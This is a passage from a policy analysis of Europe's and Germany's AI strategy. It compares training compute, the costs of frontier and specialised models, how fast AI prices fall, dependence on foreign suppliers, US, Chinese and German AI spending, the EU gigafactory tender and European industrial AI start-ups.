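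The next table applies the same speed to larger models. It assumes that the 100-billion-parameter Soofi would train on as many tokens as Soofi S, and covers two cases, one in which the model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token and one in which it uses all of them. The last column assumes that Munich has 3,000 B200s, as in the earlier estimate. For the frontier model, Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

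| Model | Operations | Time on 512 B200s | Time on 3,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 5 × 10²³ | 21 days | 3.5 days |
| 100 billion parameters, a tenth active | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 64 days | 11 days |
| 100 billion parameters, all active | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 640 days | 110 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 55 years | 9 years |

The Munich data centre could easily train the planned Soofi model, at least in its sparse version, but not a model like Grok 4, which is no longer new.

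The gap looks less hopeless when measured in money. At €3 per GPU-hour, the Soofi S run cost about €760,000, and a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about €740 million, which Germany could afford. But CFG's estimate is more than 40 times as high, because a frontier lab also pays for staff, data and many failed experiments, and then has to start on the next model.

Current German funding is far smaller. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a €125 million competition to create up to three European frontier labs, and it hopes each winner will then raise €1 billion from investors. It planned to fund ten teams for two years from July 2026, an average of €12.5 million each. If a team spent all of that on GPU time, it could pay for about a sixtieth of the Grok 4 run, so the teams have little choice but to look for a different technical approach. SPRIND wants them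 to do this instead of trying to close the gap on the present path, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*.

### Who would use a model that is a year behind

Even if Europe paid for a large model, the model might have few users. If open models trail the frontier by three or four months, as Kaltheuner reports, a European model a year behind the frontier would be eight or nine months behind models that anyone can download for free. A machine builder in Stuttgart would have little reason to choose it.

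Something like this already happens in EU research. *The gaps in Europe's Frontier AI Strategy*, a blog post by the Belgian AI company Epotentia, describes projects that win funding to train a model from scratch. By the time the model is ready eighteen months later, three newer open models outperform it. Epotentia's business is adapting existing models, and it would rather see the money go there, but the problem it describes is real.

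Experts without that interest have similar doubts. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), Patrick Glauner of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology recommends efficient models and concrete applications over ever larger language models. Björn Ommer adds that a frontier language model needs far more resources than other kinds of model and is also expensive to run and keep secure.

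The best reply, which Epotentia accepts, is that the ability to build a model is worth having even if the model itself is not. If licences change or export restrictions tighten, Europe will need people who can train a replacement, and developing that expertise takes time.

Building Soofi S taught its team lessons that should make the next German model better. The leaked exam questions were one such lesson. Another came from a mathematics test on which the model first scored 9.8 percent, because the testing software cut off its answers before it had finished. After the team fixed this, the model scored 79.4 percent. The team also ran a last stage of training, found no clear benefit and discarded the result.

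But experience with 512 chips only partly prepares a team for a training run a thousand times larger, and without enough chips, even a skilled team could not replace a frontier model in time to help. Europe therefore needs computing power as well as skills for the insurance to work.

A European frontier model also needs users who keep paying for new versions. KIberblick argues that purchasing is the most effective tool, and public offices could become the first customers, as they did for the Munich cloud. They would then have to use a weaker model than they could get elsewhere. That may be acceptable for summarising planning applications, but it could be too risky for defending a hospital against hackers.

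## The case for adopting the best AI available

Supporters of the third view think a country becomes prosperous by using AI widely, whoever made it, so they would not put a national cloud or a national model first. They would advise German factories, offices and ministries to buy the best model on the market, as a hospital could do to defend itself against hackers. AlterNet's *US allies facing dire threat MAGA isn't telling you about* quotes the American economist Paul Krugman on the general principle: "The big benefits of IT come from applying it, rather than creating it."

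### Rules instead of champions

*Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths*, published on 19 February 2026 by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, argues that the rules a developer follows matter more than its nationality. A European company can also build a biased model or take work that offends European standards. Bruegel's example is the French IT company Capgemini's contract with the American immigration enforcement agency. Bruegel therefore calls for firmer enforcement of the AI Act, perhaps through a body independent of the European Commission, and opposes "buy European" rules.

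Like Kaltheuner, Bruegel doubts that any lead at the frontier will last. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing, and rivals can copy a strong model by training a new one on its output, a method called distillation. Reports suggest that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models. Bruegel would prefer Europe to integrate AI into its industrial production and learn how to turn adoption into higher productivity, which it thinks the United States has not yet managed. Bruegel would limit public spending on computing power to what the economy needs to survive a disruption.

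Good law can control how a foreign supplier behaves while it serves Europe, but it cannot make the supplier stay if the supplier's own government orders it to leave. The case for relying on foreign AI under good law therefore also depends on some other protection against a cut-off.

### What American laboratories need from Europe

*Europe's AI Strategy* (Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx, 2026), written for the Berlin economic policy think tank Dezernat Zukunft, suggests that American AI laboratories' need for foreign customers could provide that protection. It estimates that the laboratories could sell to about 220 million white-collar workers in the United States and allied countries. To earn the return they expect, they would need around $800 a month per worker, compared with an average of $46 per person today. If they could sell only to the 70 million in the United States, they would need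 $2,400 a month per worker.

Both versions come to roughly $2 trillion a year. The authors find even $800 hard to believe and conclude that Washington cannot close the European market without ruining the laboratories' business.

But their calculation removes every allied market at once. If Europe had half of the 150 million workers outside the United States, losing Europe alone would raise the necessary income to about $1,200 per worker. That would hurt, but much less than $2,400. A government acting for security reasons might also accept losses that investors would not. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues concede that Washington can hold back the most capable models until an open one catches up, but they think this matters mainly for cybersecurity and research.

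They also argue that models are likely to become a commodity, with the software around them earning the profit, because open models follow the frontier so closely. In June, a million tokens cost 24 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.60 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They report that only 1.6 percent of Claude's code deals with the AI model, though lines of code are a poor measure of value. The $60 billion that SpaceX paid for the coding tool Cursor is more persuasive evidence, because Cursor adapted its own model from a Chinese open one.

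They therefore oppose the EU's plan to spend €20 billion on five AI gigafactories for training European foundation models. They say that nobody in Europe apart from Mistral develops such models, which is too sweeping given Soofi and Aleph Alpha. They conclude that the gigafactories could prove expensive and little used, but chips bought for training can also run other people's models. They do want more data centres for running models in Europe, but doubt that the state should pay for them.

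### Chip-making equipment as leverage

Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues would have Europe focus on hardware, where other countries already depend on it. To print the finest circuits, chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light machines from the Dutch company ASML. The German companies Trumpf and Zeiss make essential parts of these machines. Trumpf's lasers heat droplets of tin until they give off the EUV light, and Zeiss's mirrors focus it. If Washington restricted access to AI models, Europe could in principle restrict exports of the machines needed to make the next generation of American AI chips.

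The authors admit that this lever is risky to rely on, because ASML needs American supplies. American pressure has kept its EUV machines out of China since 2019. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) counts lithography, the printing of circuits, among the chokepoints the United States uses for its own purposes.

Stopping deliveries of ASML's EUV machines would also work slowly, because the machines already in factories would keep printing chips until they needed parts, while a model supplier can cut off a customer in minutes. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer before any American laboratory did. Europe's control over the machines is probably more useful in negotiations over long-term access to AI. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that middle powers insist on getting frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and EUV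 machines are one of the few things Europe could offer or withhold in return.

### Scarce inputs and late imitation

In a policy brief for the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS) in Brussels, Antonio Calcara (2026) starts from what Europe cannot make. He reports that imports account for 70 to 90 percent of investment in AI, and that even the United States relies on foreign components. He considers high-bandwidth memory, which supplies GPUs with data quickly, the main bottleneck. Most of it comes from East Asia, and South Korean chip capacity is reportedly sold out for two to three years. Calcara wants European governments and companies to pool their orders so that sellers take them seriously, and to work more closely with South Korea and Japan.

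He would then concentrate on applications for particular sectors, and his main example is health care. Europe's universal health systems hold rich records, and the European Health Data Space will give researchers a common framework for using them. Success there would depend more on good data and trusted rules than on a European chip or language model.

Calcara's reasoning is partly outdated because it relies on analysts who think that frontier models are improving only in small steps. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the average capability of models on sale rose by nearly 1.5 standard deviations between January 2025 and July 2026. Rapid progress doesn't weaken the case for applications, but it makes access to the newest models more valuable than Calcara assumes.

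In *Why Europe could benefit from the end of the AI hype*, Hullin and Schwab (2026) of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, worry more about timing. They consider the AI boom a bubble and think the greatest danger is that Europe copies it late and on other people's terms, so they would set clear priorities instead of subsidising scale and speed. A latecomer can pay peak prices for chips just before a glut makes them cheap. But if there is no bubble, holding back would leave Europe short of computing power when it needs it. By September, Bruegel (2026) was describing Europe's shortage of AI computing as pressing, with slow permits and grid connections among the causes.

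### Common ground with the industrial view

Much of this is similar to what German ministers say. Bruegel wants companies to adapt models with small, specific datasets from their own business, and Calcara wants shared data pools for manufacturing. Both believe that applications matter most.

The two sides disagree about what Germany has to own. Supporters of adoption don't think the underlying model has to be German or the chips have to be in Munich. A machine builder could rent an American model this year and download a Chinese one the next. They accept the Munich cloud as a business that competes for customers, but they don't think it should be protected if another provider serves those customers better.

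They also have less reason to favour factories. Manufacturing is only a fifth of the economy, so a 1 percent rise in productivity everywhere else adds as much to output as a 4 percent rise in manufacturing. The 1 percent rise may be easier to achieve, in places such as hospitals, insurers and town halls.

### How fast AI gets cheaper

The economic case for this view depends on falling prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of five tests of mathematics, science and games, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

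The price of AI that achieves a given score falls fastest when the score is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A country that pays to reach the frontier therefore gets an ability that loses most of its market value within a year, while a customer can wait for the price to drop.

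Other measurements show much slower price declines. Zhu found that list prices per token, adjusted for the models' capability, fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no fall in the last seven months. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of completed tasks, though the data covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's result. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates of annual declines ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and method.

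One reason for the disagreement is that a company benefits fully from improvements in AI only if it keeps switching models. The price of an existing model falls only about 7 percent a year in Zhu's data. Most of the improvement comes from new models that do more for a similar price.

### Buying now or waiting a year

Suppose a machine builder receives 20,000 service reports a year. An AI system could read each one, search the manuals and draft a repair plan for a technician to check. These figures are invented:

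- Connecting the system to the company's records costs €200,000, mostly for staff time.
- Using the model costs €3 per report, or €60,000 in the first year, and then falls 13-fold a year.
- The system saves €150,000 of work in its first year of use, while staff are learning, and €300,000 in every later year.

| Net result in thousands of euros | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
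| Buys now | −110 | 295 | 300 | 485 |
| Waits a year | 0 | −55 | 300 | 245 |

Waiting avoids the first year's bill of €60,000 but loses a year's saving of €300,000, so it costs the company €240,000. The speed of the price fall does not change this gap, because a company that buys now also gets the lower prices later. At Zhu's rate of 40 percent a year, the totals for buying now and for waiting both drop by about €53,000.

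But the early buyer gets them only if it switches models. If it kept its first model and the price fell just 7 percent a year, its advantage over a company that waited for a cheaper model would shrink to about €140,000.

Waiting makes sense when the first year's bill is larger than a full year's saving. At €20 per report, the bill would be €400,000, and the company would do better to wait. If it started immediately, its result by the end of the third year would depend on how fast prices fell. The project would earn about €217,000 if they fell 13-fold each year, but lose €134,000 if they fell 40 percent a year.

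The early buyer also gains experience. By the time the other company starts, the early buyer's technicians have checked 20,000 drafts and know which faults the model misjudges, and their corrections can serve as training data. In *Why Europe's hidden AI advantage lies in the application layer*, Baqué, who runs Neural Concept, calls the advantage of early movers compounding. Neural Concept sells AI for engineering, so Baqué has an interest in customers who don't wait. In the example, though, the late company catches up in its second year of use. The early one would pull further ahead only if it used its savings to win more customers, whose reports then improved the system again.

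There is also a good argument for caution, because the project may fail. Calcara describes a "pilot purgatory" in which most European companies experiment with AI but few extend it across their main operations. If the system saved nothing, the early buyer would lose €260,000. If waiting a year would reveal, at no cost, whether such systems work, buying now would pay only if the chance of success were above 52 percent. A trial on one type of machine would reduce the possible loss and still let the company start learning.

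### If suppliers cut access

The obvious objection to adopting the best AI available is dependence on foreign suppliers. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide, though The Next Web (2026) reported that its less powerful models stayed available. Dubach, in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?*, agrees with Krugman that Europe applies technology well, but says Krugman's advice assumes access without friction or politics. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, expects in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI will soon be scarce and selective, which would ruin plans built on good-enough models.

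IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order was probably not aimed at Europe, since American users lost the models as well. That does little to help a manufacturer whose system has stopped. It matters more that Washington reversed the ban and that customers have alternatives. According to CEPA's *AI Confusion*, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 costs half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and is not far behind it, and nobody can take back a downloaded copy.

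A downloaded model would probably do for the service reports, but it would be a much worse substitute for a company defending its network against attackers who have a newer model. Developers could also stop releasing new open models, as Cyron and Jitsev fear. Calcara himself notes that Meta and Alibaba now focus more on commercial models.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that a responsible middle power should not forgo frontier AI. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he also wants such countries to build their own models together. Countries could do both, but that would cost far more than just buying frontier AI.

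### Who keeps the gain

Adopters could also get the technology but keep little of the profit. In *Europe's Tech Lag*, Krugman imagined that America produced all the world's technology. He argued that this would not make Americans richer than Europeans if technology companies competed, because lower prices would pass the gains to users in both places. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and Luis Garicano disputed his account. DeLong (2026), another American economist, agreed with Krugman that the benefits of American information technology go mainly to its users everywhere.

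The machine builder's case shows why competition matters. A supplier without rivals could charge nearly all of the €300,000 a year that the system saves. If an open model did the job equally well with the same number of tokens, the €60,000 bill would fall to €9,000 at the prices Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues found. The expensive supplier could then charge more only for what its model did better.

Switching AI models also costs money. If it required €100,000 of rework, a supplier could raise its prices by nearly that much before the customer left. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues fear a similar problem on a large scale, in which American cloud companies build AI into their products and Europe again pays high margins for them. Calcara proposes encouraging standard interfaces and rules that let customers take their data elsewhere.

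The machine builder doesn't have to wait for those rules. If it keeps 500 old service reports that record which repairs worked, it can test each new model on them and switch to a cheaper one when it passes.

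## How German spending compares with American and Chinese spending

The United States and China spend far more on AI than Germany does, which is the usual objection to Germany's plans. A country that wants its own models or data centres has to spend heavily itself, while a company that rents its models can leave that spending to others. The size of the gap depends on what one counts, and published comparisons often mix investors' money, companies' spending on data centres, public programmes and computing power.

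The sums also overlap. If an investor puts a dollar into OpenAI, OpenAI can spend it on cloud computing from Oracle, and Oracle can use it to buy chips from Nvidia. The same dollar then appears as private investment, as Oracle's capital spending and as Nvidia's revenue. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter. That revenue is a good measure of how fast the boom is moving, but most of it also appears in the figures of Nvidia's customers.

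### Investors' money

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States, $20.9 billion in Europe, $12.4 billion in China and $3.9 billion in Germany. These figures cover venture capital and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They therefore exclude Google's data centres, Siemens' research budget and the Munich cloud.

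The American figure is 73 times the German one, or about 18 times per head. A few very large deals account for much of the difference. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round alone was nearly twice the European total.

The gap also differs greatly between kinds of AI. In generative AI, which produces text, images and code, American companies attracted $163.6 billion and European ones $3.2 billion, a ratio of 51 to 1. In all other AI, American companies attracted $122.2 billion and European ones $17.7 billion, a ratio of 7 to 1. Germany has more or less given up on winning in chatbots, so the smaller ratio is closer to the gap it faces, though only roughly, because that category includes much besides AI for factories. Private investment grew by 160 percent in the United States in 2025 and by 7 percent in Europe, so the overall gap is widening.

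These figures understate China's spending. They place China behind Europe and, per head, behind Germany, at $9 to Germany's $46. Stanford HAI warns that they leave out Chinese state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year, enough to bring China roughly level with Europe. Spending in recent years was probably well above that average. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Beijing has set up national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures over 18 months.

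But the larger omission is spending by established companies. Alibaba and Tencent pay for data centres from profits, loans and share sales, and none of that spending counts as private investment in this sense.

### American and Chinese data centres

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up the capital spending that five American companies expect for 2026 and got as much as $828 billion. Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, up to $88 billion. These totals cover everything the companies build worldwide, including data centres in Germany, Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets.

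Without SpaceX, the companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated. At that rate they spend the €1 billion cost of the Munich cloud's first stage about every 12 hours. (Conversions here use $1.18 to the euro and 6.7 yuan to the dollar.)

The five companies may not keep spending at this rate. Four of them spent more on buildings and equipment in that quarter than their operations brought in, and the pace now depends partly on lenders and shareholders. If it slowed, the gap in new spending would narrow, but the companies would still have the data centres they have already built.

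The best estimate for China is in Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. The American research firm expects Chinese capital spending on AI to double this year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), and puts the Chinese build-out at 15 to 20 percent of the American one. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) describes the $139 billion as the spending of 13 listed companies. That would leave out ByteDance, the unlisted owner of TikTok and one of the biggest buyers of AI chips in China.

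In May, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was considering up to $70 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from roughly $25 billion in 2025 (summarized by Aesop Academy, 2026). The company planned to pay for most of this from its profits. By September it was also arranging a $29.6 billion loan (Caixin, *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions*, 2026). ByteDance is clearly spending heavily, but neither report establishes that it will reach $70 billion.

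Rhodium appears to have left ByteDance out, judging by the figures for Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter, according to The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Tencent spent 53 billion that quarter, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. In the third quarter Alibaba spent 50.5 billion and Tencent 63.6 billion, according to CFi.CN's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026). At that pace, the two would spend about 470 billion yuan a year, half of Rhodium's total. If the total also included ByteDance's $70 billion, that would account for the other half and leave nothing for China's other technology and telecommunications companies. If ByteDance needs to be added, China's total could be as high as $209 billion, a quarter of what the five American companies plan to spend.

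Tencent's payments were unusually high because it was paying suppliers in advance, so this is an upper estimate. Tencent expects its spending to stay near the current level through 2027 and then fall. Alibaba expects its peak in spending to last until mid-2028.

In June, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese government was preparing to build a national network of data centres for 2 trillion yuan over five years, or about $60 billion a year, with at least 80 percent Chinese chips. Trivium China (2026) pointed out that officials had given the same number in January 2025 as a projection of the total investment the programme would generate. Some of this money is presumably already in the budgets of Alibaba and its competitors, so adding the full amount to those budgets could count it twice.

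Even estimates from the same research firm can differ. BOFIT cites a Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies in 2025. Rhodium's later figure of 15 to 20 percent implies a ratio of between 5 and 7 to 1 in 2026. But if American spending grew by 84 percent and Chinese spending by 103 percent, the ratio would have fallen only to about 9 to 1. The two estimates must cover different companies or different kinds of spending, so reading them as a trend would make China seem to be catching up much faster than it is.

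### What Germany spends

Under its High-Tech Agenda, the German government has promised €18 billion before 2029 for six fields: AI, quantum technology, microchips, biotechnology, fusion and clean energy, and climate-neutral transport. An equal share for AI would be €3 billion, or less than €1 billion a year. AI's actual share may be larger, but Amazon spends the equivalent of all €18 billion in about five weeks.

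Siemens plans to invest more than €1 billion in industrial AI over three years, Forsdick reported. Part of the money is meant for the model that Koerte says could shorten engineering projects by up to 40 percent. Bosch announced in June 2025 that it would invest more than €2.5 billion in AI by the end of 2027. That total includes driver assistance as well as factory software, so only part of it is for industrial AI, meaning AI for machines and production.

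Foreign companies are spending on a similar scale in Germany. Google said in November 2025 that it would invest $6.4 billion in German cloud infrastructure between 2026 and 2029. *Germany AI in Manufacturing*, a market guide from the US International Trade Administration, lists €7.8 billion from Amazon and €3.2 billion from Microsoft. Amazon's total is the largest of the three, but it covers spending through 2040.

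| Programme | Total | Period | Rough yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Tech Agenda, all six fields | €18 billion | before 2029 | €5 billion |
| Bosch, AI | more than €2.5 billion | to the end of 2027 | €1 billion |
| Siemens, industrial AI | more than €1 billion | three years | €0.3 billion |
| Google, German data centres | €5.4 billion | 2026–29 | €1.4 billion |
| Amazon, German cloud | €7.8 billion | to 2040 | €0.5 billion |

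Google alone plans to put more into German data centres each year than Deutsche Telekom and its partners put into the first stage in Munich. The biggest German project is also private. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, announced an €11 billion data centre at Lübbenau in Brandenburg in November 2025. Accounts of Germany's strategy that mention only Munich understate the computing capacity the country will have once the Lübbenau site is finished.

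Public spending is the hardest to compare. According to Stanford HAI, the United States spent about $20.4 billion on AI between 2013 and 2024, all of Europe about $3.7 billion and Germany $505 million. But the American figure includes both contracts and grants, while the European ones include only contracts. Germany supports AI mainly through research funding, and its federal AI strategy of 2020 alone set aside about €5 billion through 2025. The German figure therefore leaves out most of the country's public spending on AI. German contracting has still risen sharply, with 40 percent of the contracts dating from 2024.

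### Computing power

Electrical power is a better measure than money for comparing data centres, because it doesn't depend on exchange rates or on who owns the building. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a study by Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that at the end of 2026 the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, China over 24, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa together about 14. The Munich cloud will have 20 megawatts, about one seven-hundredth of the total for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

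Developers planned OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for about 1.2 gigawatts and more than 400,000 Nvidia chips, which is 60 times the power of the expanded Munich centre and over 40 times the number of chips that centre opened with. In China, the largest tenant rents a fifth of the country's capacity, or nearly 5 gigawatts, about 240 times the Munich centre's capacity. Chinese builders can finish 100 megawatts, five times the Munich centre's capacity, in 12 months.

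These totals cover all data centres, many of which were built before the AI boom to run websites and company software. The United States has four times the total data-centre capacity of Europe and its neighbours. The gap is wider for AI computing alone, where the Europe 2031 group estimates America's share at 80 percent and Europe's at 5 percent, a ratio of 16 to 1. China's total also overstates its position, since Chinese AI chips generally do less work per watt than Nvidia's.

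| Measure | United States | China | Europe | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $20.9 billion | $3.9 billion |
| The same without generative AI | $122.2 billion | $10.9 billion | $17.7 billion | no figure |
| Capital spending of large technology companies, 2026 | up to $828 billion | $139 billion, perhaps $209 billion with ByteDance | no comparable total | no comparable total |
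| Public AI contracts, yearly average 2013–24 | $1.7 billion, including grants | no figure | $0.3 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | 14 GW, with the Middle East and Africa | no figure |

### The EU's gigafactories

The EU hopes to narrow the gap in computing power with AI gigafactories, and on 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each is to have at least 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip drew 1.8 kilowatts, as in Munich's B200 servers, 100,000 chips would draw about 180 megawatts. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, spoke of computing power on a gigawatt scale, which is roughly what all seven sites would draw together.

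The programme has a headline value of €30 billion, with about €10 billion from public money and €20 billion from private investors, but very little of this is certain. *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories*, a dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, sets out the EU's part. Up to four smaller sites can each get €100 million in a first phase and €400 million in a second. Up to three larger sites can each get €200 million and then €800 million. The EU would therefore contribute up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, and the 18 participating countries have to at least match both sums.

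The EU has committed only the first €1 billion. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for the years after 2027, which the member states have yet to adopt. With the countries' share, the first phase comes to about €2 billion of public money, a fifteenth of the €30 billion headline figure. The full €30 billion, if it materializes, would be about 4 percent of what the five American companies plan to spend this year.

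The public money also comes only once a gigafactory is running. The EU and the member states promise to buy computing time but will not pay towards construction, so private investors must first raise the €4–5 billion or more that each site costs.

German companies at first wanted to bid together for an EU gigafactory. That plan failed, partly because SAP and Siemens showed little interest. By July, Deutsche Telekom, Schwarz Digits and a partnership of the cloud company Ionos and the builder Hochtief were preparing rival bids. SAP and Siemens are among the firms that German industrial AI is supposed to depend on, and their reluctance suggests that they did not see a gigafactory as essential to it. The deadline for bids was 12 November, and the EU plans to choose the winners in early 2027.

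### Höttges's objections

Three days before the deadline, Telekom's chief executive, Höttges, said he was disappointed with the terms. He had expected public buyers to guarantee the use of 30 to 35 percent of a site. Bernhard reported that Höttges reads the guarantee as covering only the computing equipment, which would make it at most 10 to 15 percent of the whole. Höttges also said that operators must keep 60 percent of their capacity free for the public sector, and that his investors could not finance a site on those terms.

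His first complaint fits the tender quite well. The EU caps its purchases at 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. If the member states add another 17 percent, the total is 34 percent, which is the range Höttges expected. Suppose a site costs €5 billion, of which €3.5 billion is computing equipment. The public buyers would then pay up to €1.19 billion. Once the operator has also paid for electricity, staff and interest, it might need revenue of €9 billion over the life of the equipment, and the guarantee would cover 13 percent of that. (The costs are invented, but any required revenue between about €8 billion and €12 billion leads to Höttges's range.)

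Member states must at least match the EU's share, so Germany could offer more than 17 percent if it wanted a gigafactory badly enough. Höttges said that Germany absolutely needs one but that Telekom does not. That position helps Telekom in negotiations, and he may have been addressing the German government as much as the EU.

The 60 percent figure is harder to reconcile with the rest of the tender. Open Future says public authorities receive a guaranteed share of computing time in return for what they buy. In the example, they would pay for 13 percent, and by Höttges's account the operator would have to reserve another 47 percent for them without payment. No commercial operator would accept that. Perhaps the 60 percent also covers other users, such as start-ups and researchers who pay for their time. The idle capacity would then be much smaller than Höttges fears.

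A gigafactory would need about nine times as much electricity as the expanded Munich centre, so Höttges reasonably wants firmer guarantees before building one.

Open Future, a digital policy think tank, criticises the tender's rules on customers. Bidders must show that they can find customers, and they may count global cloud companies as anchor customers. Those companies could run their own services in a gigafactory without meeting all of its sovereignty conditions. Few other customers are large enough to fill such a site, so the programme may end up building data centres for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, although it was meant to end Europe's dependence on them.

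Open Future also questions whether Europe will need this kind of computing. It argues that by paying for very large sites before the demand exists, the EU pushes European developers towards the kind of AI that uses such sites. This may be the more important criticism for Germany, which has chosen specialised models.

### Where scale decides

The spending gap is close to decisive for frontier models. China spends far more on AI than Germany, but Stan reported that the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known laboratories, said "we simply can't afford to train the largest models". Revenue from Chinese laboratories covers less than 8 percent of this year's capital spending. Rhodium's Logan Wright thinks the shortage of money will probably hold China back more in the long run than the shortage of chips. Yet Chinese open models are only months behind the American ones, so a country with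 a sixth or a quarter of the American budget can follow closely even if it cannot lead, though Germany's spending is far below that level too.

Specialised models cost much less. Siemens' AI budget averages about €330 million a year. A tenth of that would rent nearly 1,300 GPUs for a full year at €3 an hour each, enough to train a model like Soofi S more than 40 times. A single training run of Grok 4's size would cost more than two years of the entire budget.

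Private investment differs in the same way. The American company Physical Intelligence, which develops general models for controlling robots, raised $600 million in November 2025. Agile Robots in Munich raised $500 million a year later. A German company can compete with sums like these, but not with the $40 billion that OpenAI raised.

The field may not stay this cheap. Forsdick mentions Prometheus, a start-up of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos that applies AI to the design and manufacture of computers, cars and jet engines. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Prometheus had started with $6.2 billion, about five times what Siemens plans to spend in three years. Funding on that scale can pay for staff as well as chips. Siemens hired its head of data and AI from Amazon, and Koerte said that such hiring takes a bigger cheque than is usual in Europe.

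### Start-ups in manufacturing

If Germany's industrial strength helps it in AI, new companies should already show signs of that advantage. Lemke (2026) looked for such signs in *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models*, a study for the Berlin think tank Interface. She sorted 24,468 active AI start-ups from the EU, Switzerland, Britain and the United States by the market they sell to, and compared the five markets with the most EU start-ups.

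| Market | EU share of start-ups (percent) | US share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing and supply chain | 45 | 39 |
| Health care and life sciences | 34 | 49 |
| General business software | 33 | 51 |
| Finance and insurance | 30 | 47 |
| Research and development tools | 29 | 57 |

Manufacturing is the only one of the five markets in which the EU is ahead. Germany has nearly a third of the EU's start-ups in this market. About 10 percent of German AI start-ups work in manufacturing, a share 57 percent higher than the EU average of roughly 6.4 percent. Lemke treats anything above 50 percent as a strong specialisation, and Germany was the only one of the six large EU countries she examined to reach that level in any market.

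This is good evidence that German founders follow the country's industrial strengths, but weaker evidence that Europe is winning. Lemke's data come from Dealroom, a company that covers Europe better than America. If Dealroom missed more than about 13 percent of the American manufacturing start-ups and none of the European ones, the EU's lead would disappear. The lead also seems to be shrinking in relative terms. Before 2023, founders started an average of 38 such companies a year in the EU and 31 in the United States. In 2023 and 2024, the averages were 55 and 48.

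A count of companies also gives a firm with five employees the same weight as one with five hundred, so a large number of start-ups does not establish industry leadership. Lemke cites an estimate that all the EU's AI start-ups in manufacturing, engineering and construction were together worth €9 billion. In November 2025, investors valued Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, at nearly three times as much. The European total has since grown, and Neura alone reached $7 billion in June 2026.

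Lemke notes that the study does not cover China, which she calls the main competitor where AI and manufacturing meet. The study can therefore support the claim that Europe is ahead of America in numbers, but not that Europe leads the world.

On this evidence, Germany can afford to compete in specialised models but not to lead in frontier ones. A count of the money going into industrial AI alone, with China included, could change that conclusion. If the Americans or Chinese were also outspending Europe by 14 to 1 in factory software and robots, Germany's large number of start-ups would do little to offset the gap.

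A more informative experiment would be to train increasingly large versions of the same robot model on the same demonstrations, using ten times as much computing at each step, and count how often each version drops a part. If failures levelled off after the first few steps, a centre like Munich's would be big enough and more chips would be a poor use of German money. If failures kept falling at every step, specialised models would need scale too, and Germany would have to build or rent gigafactories.

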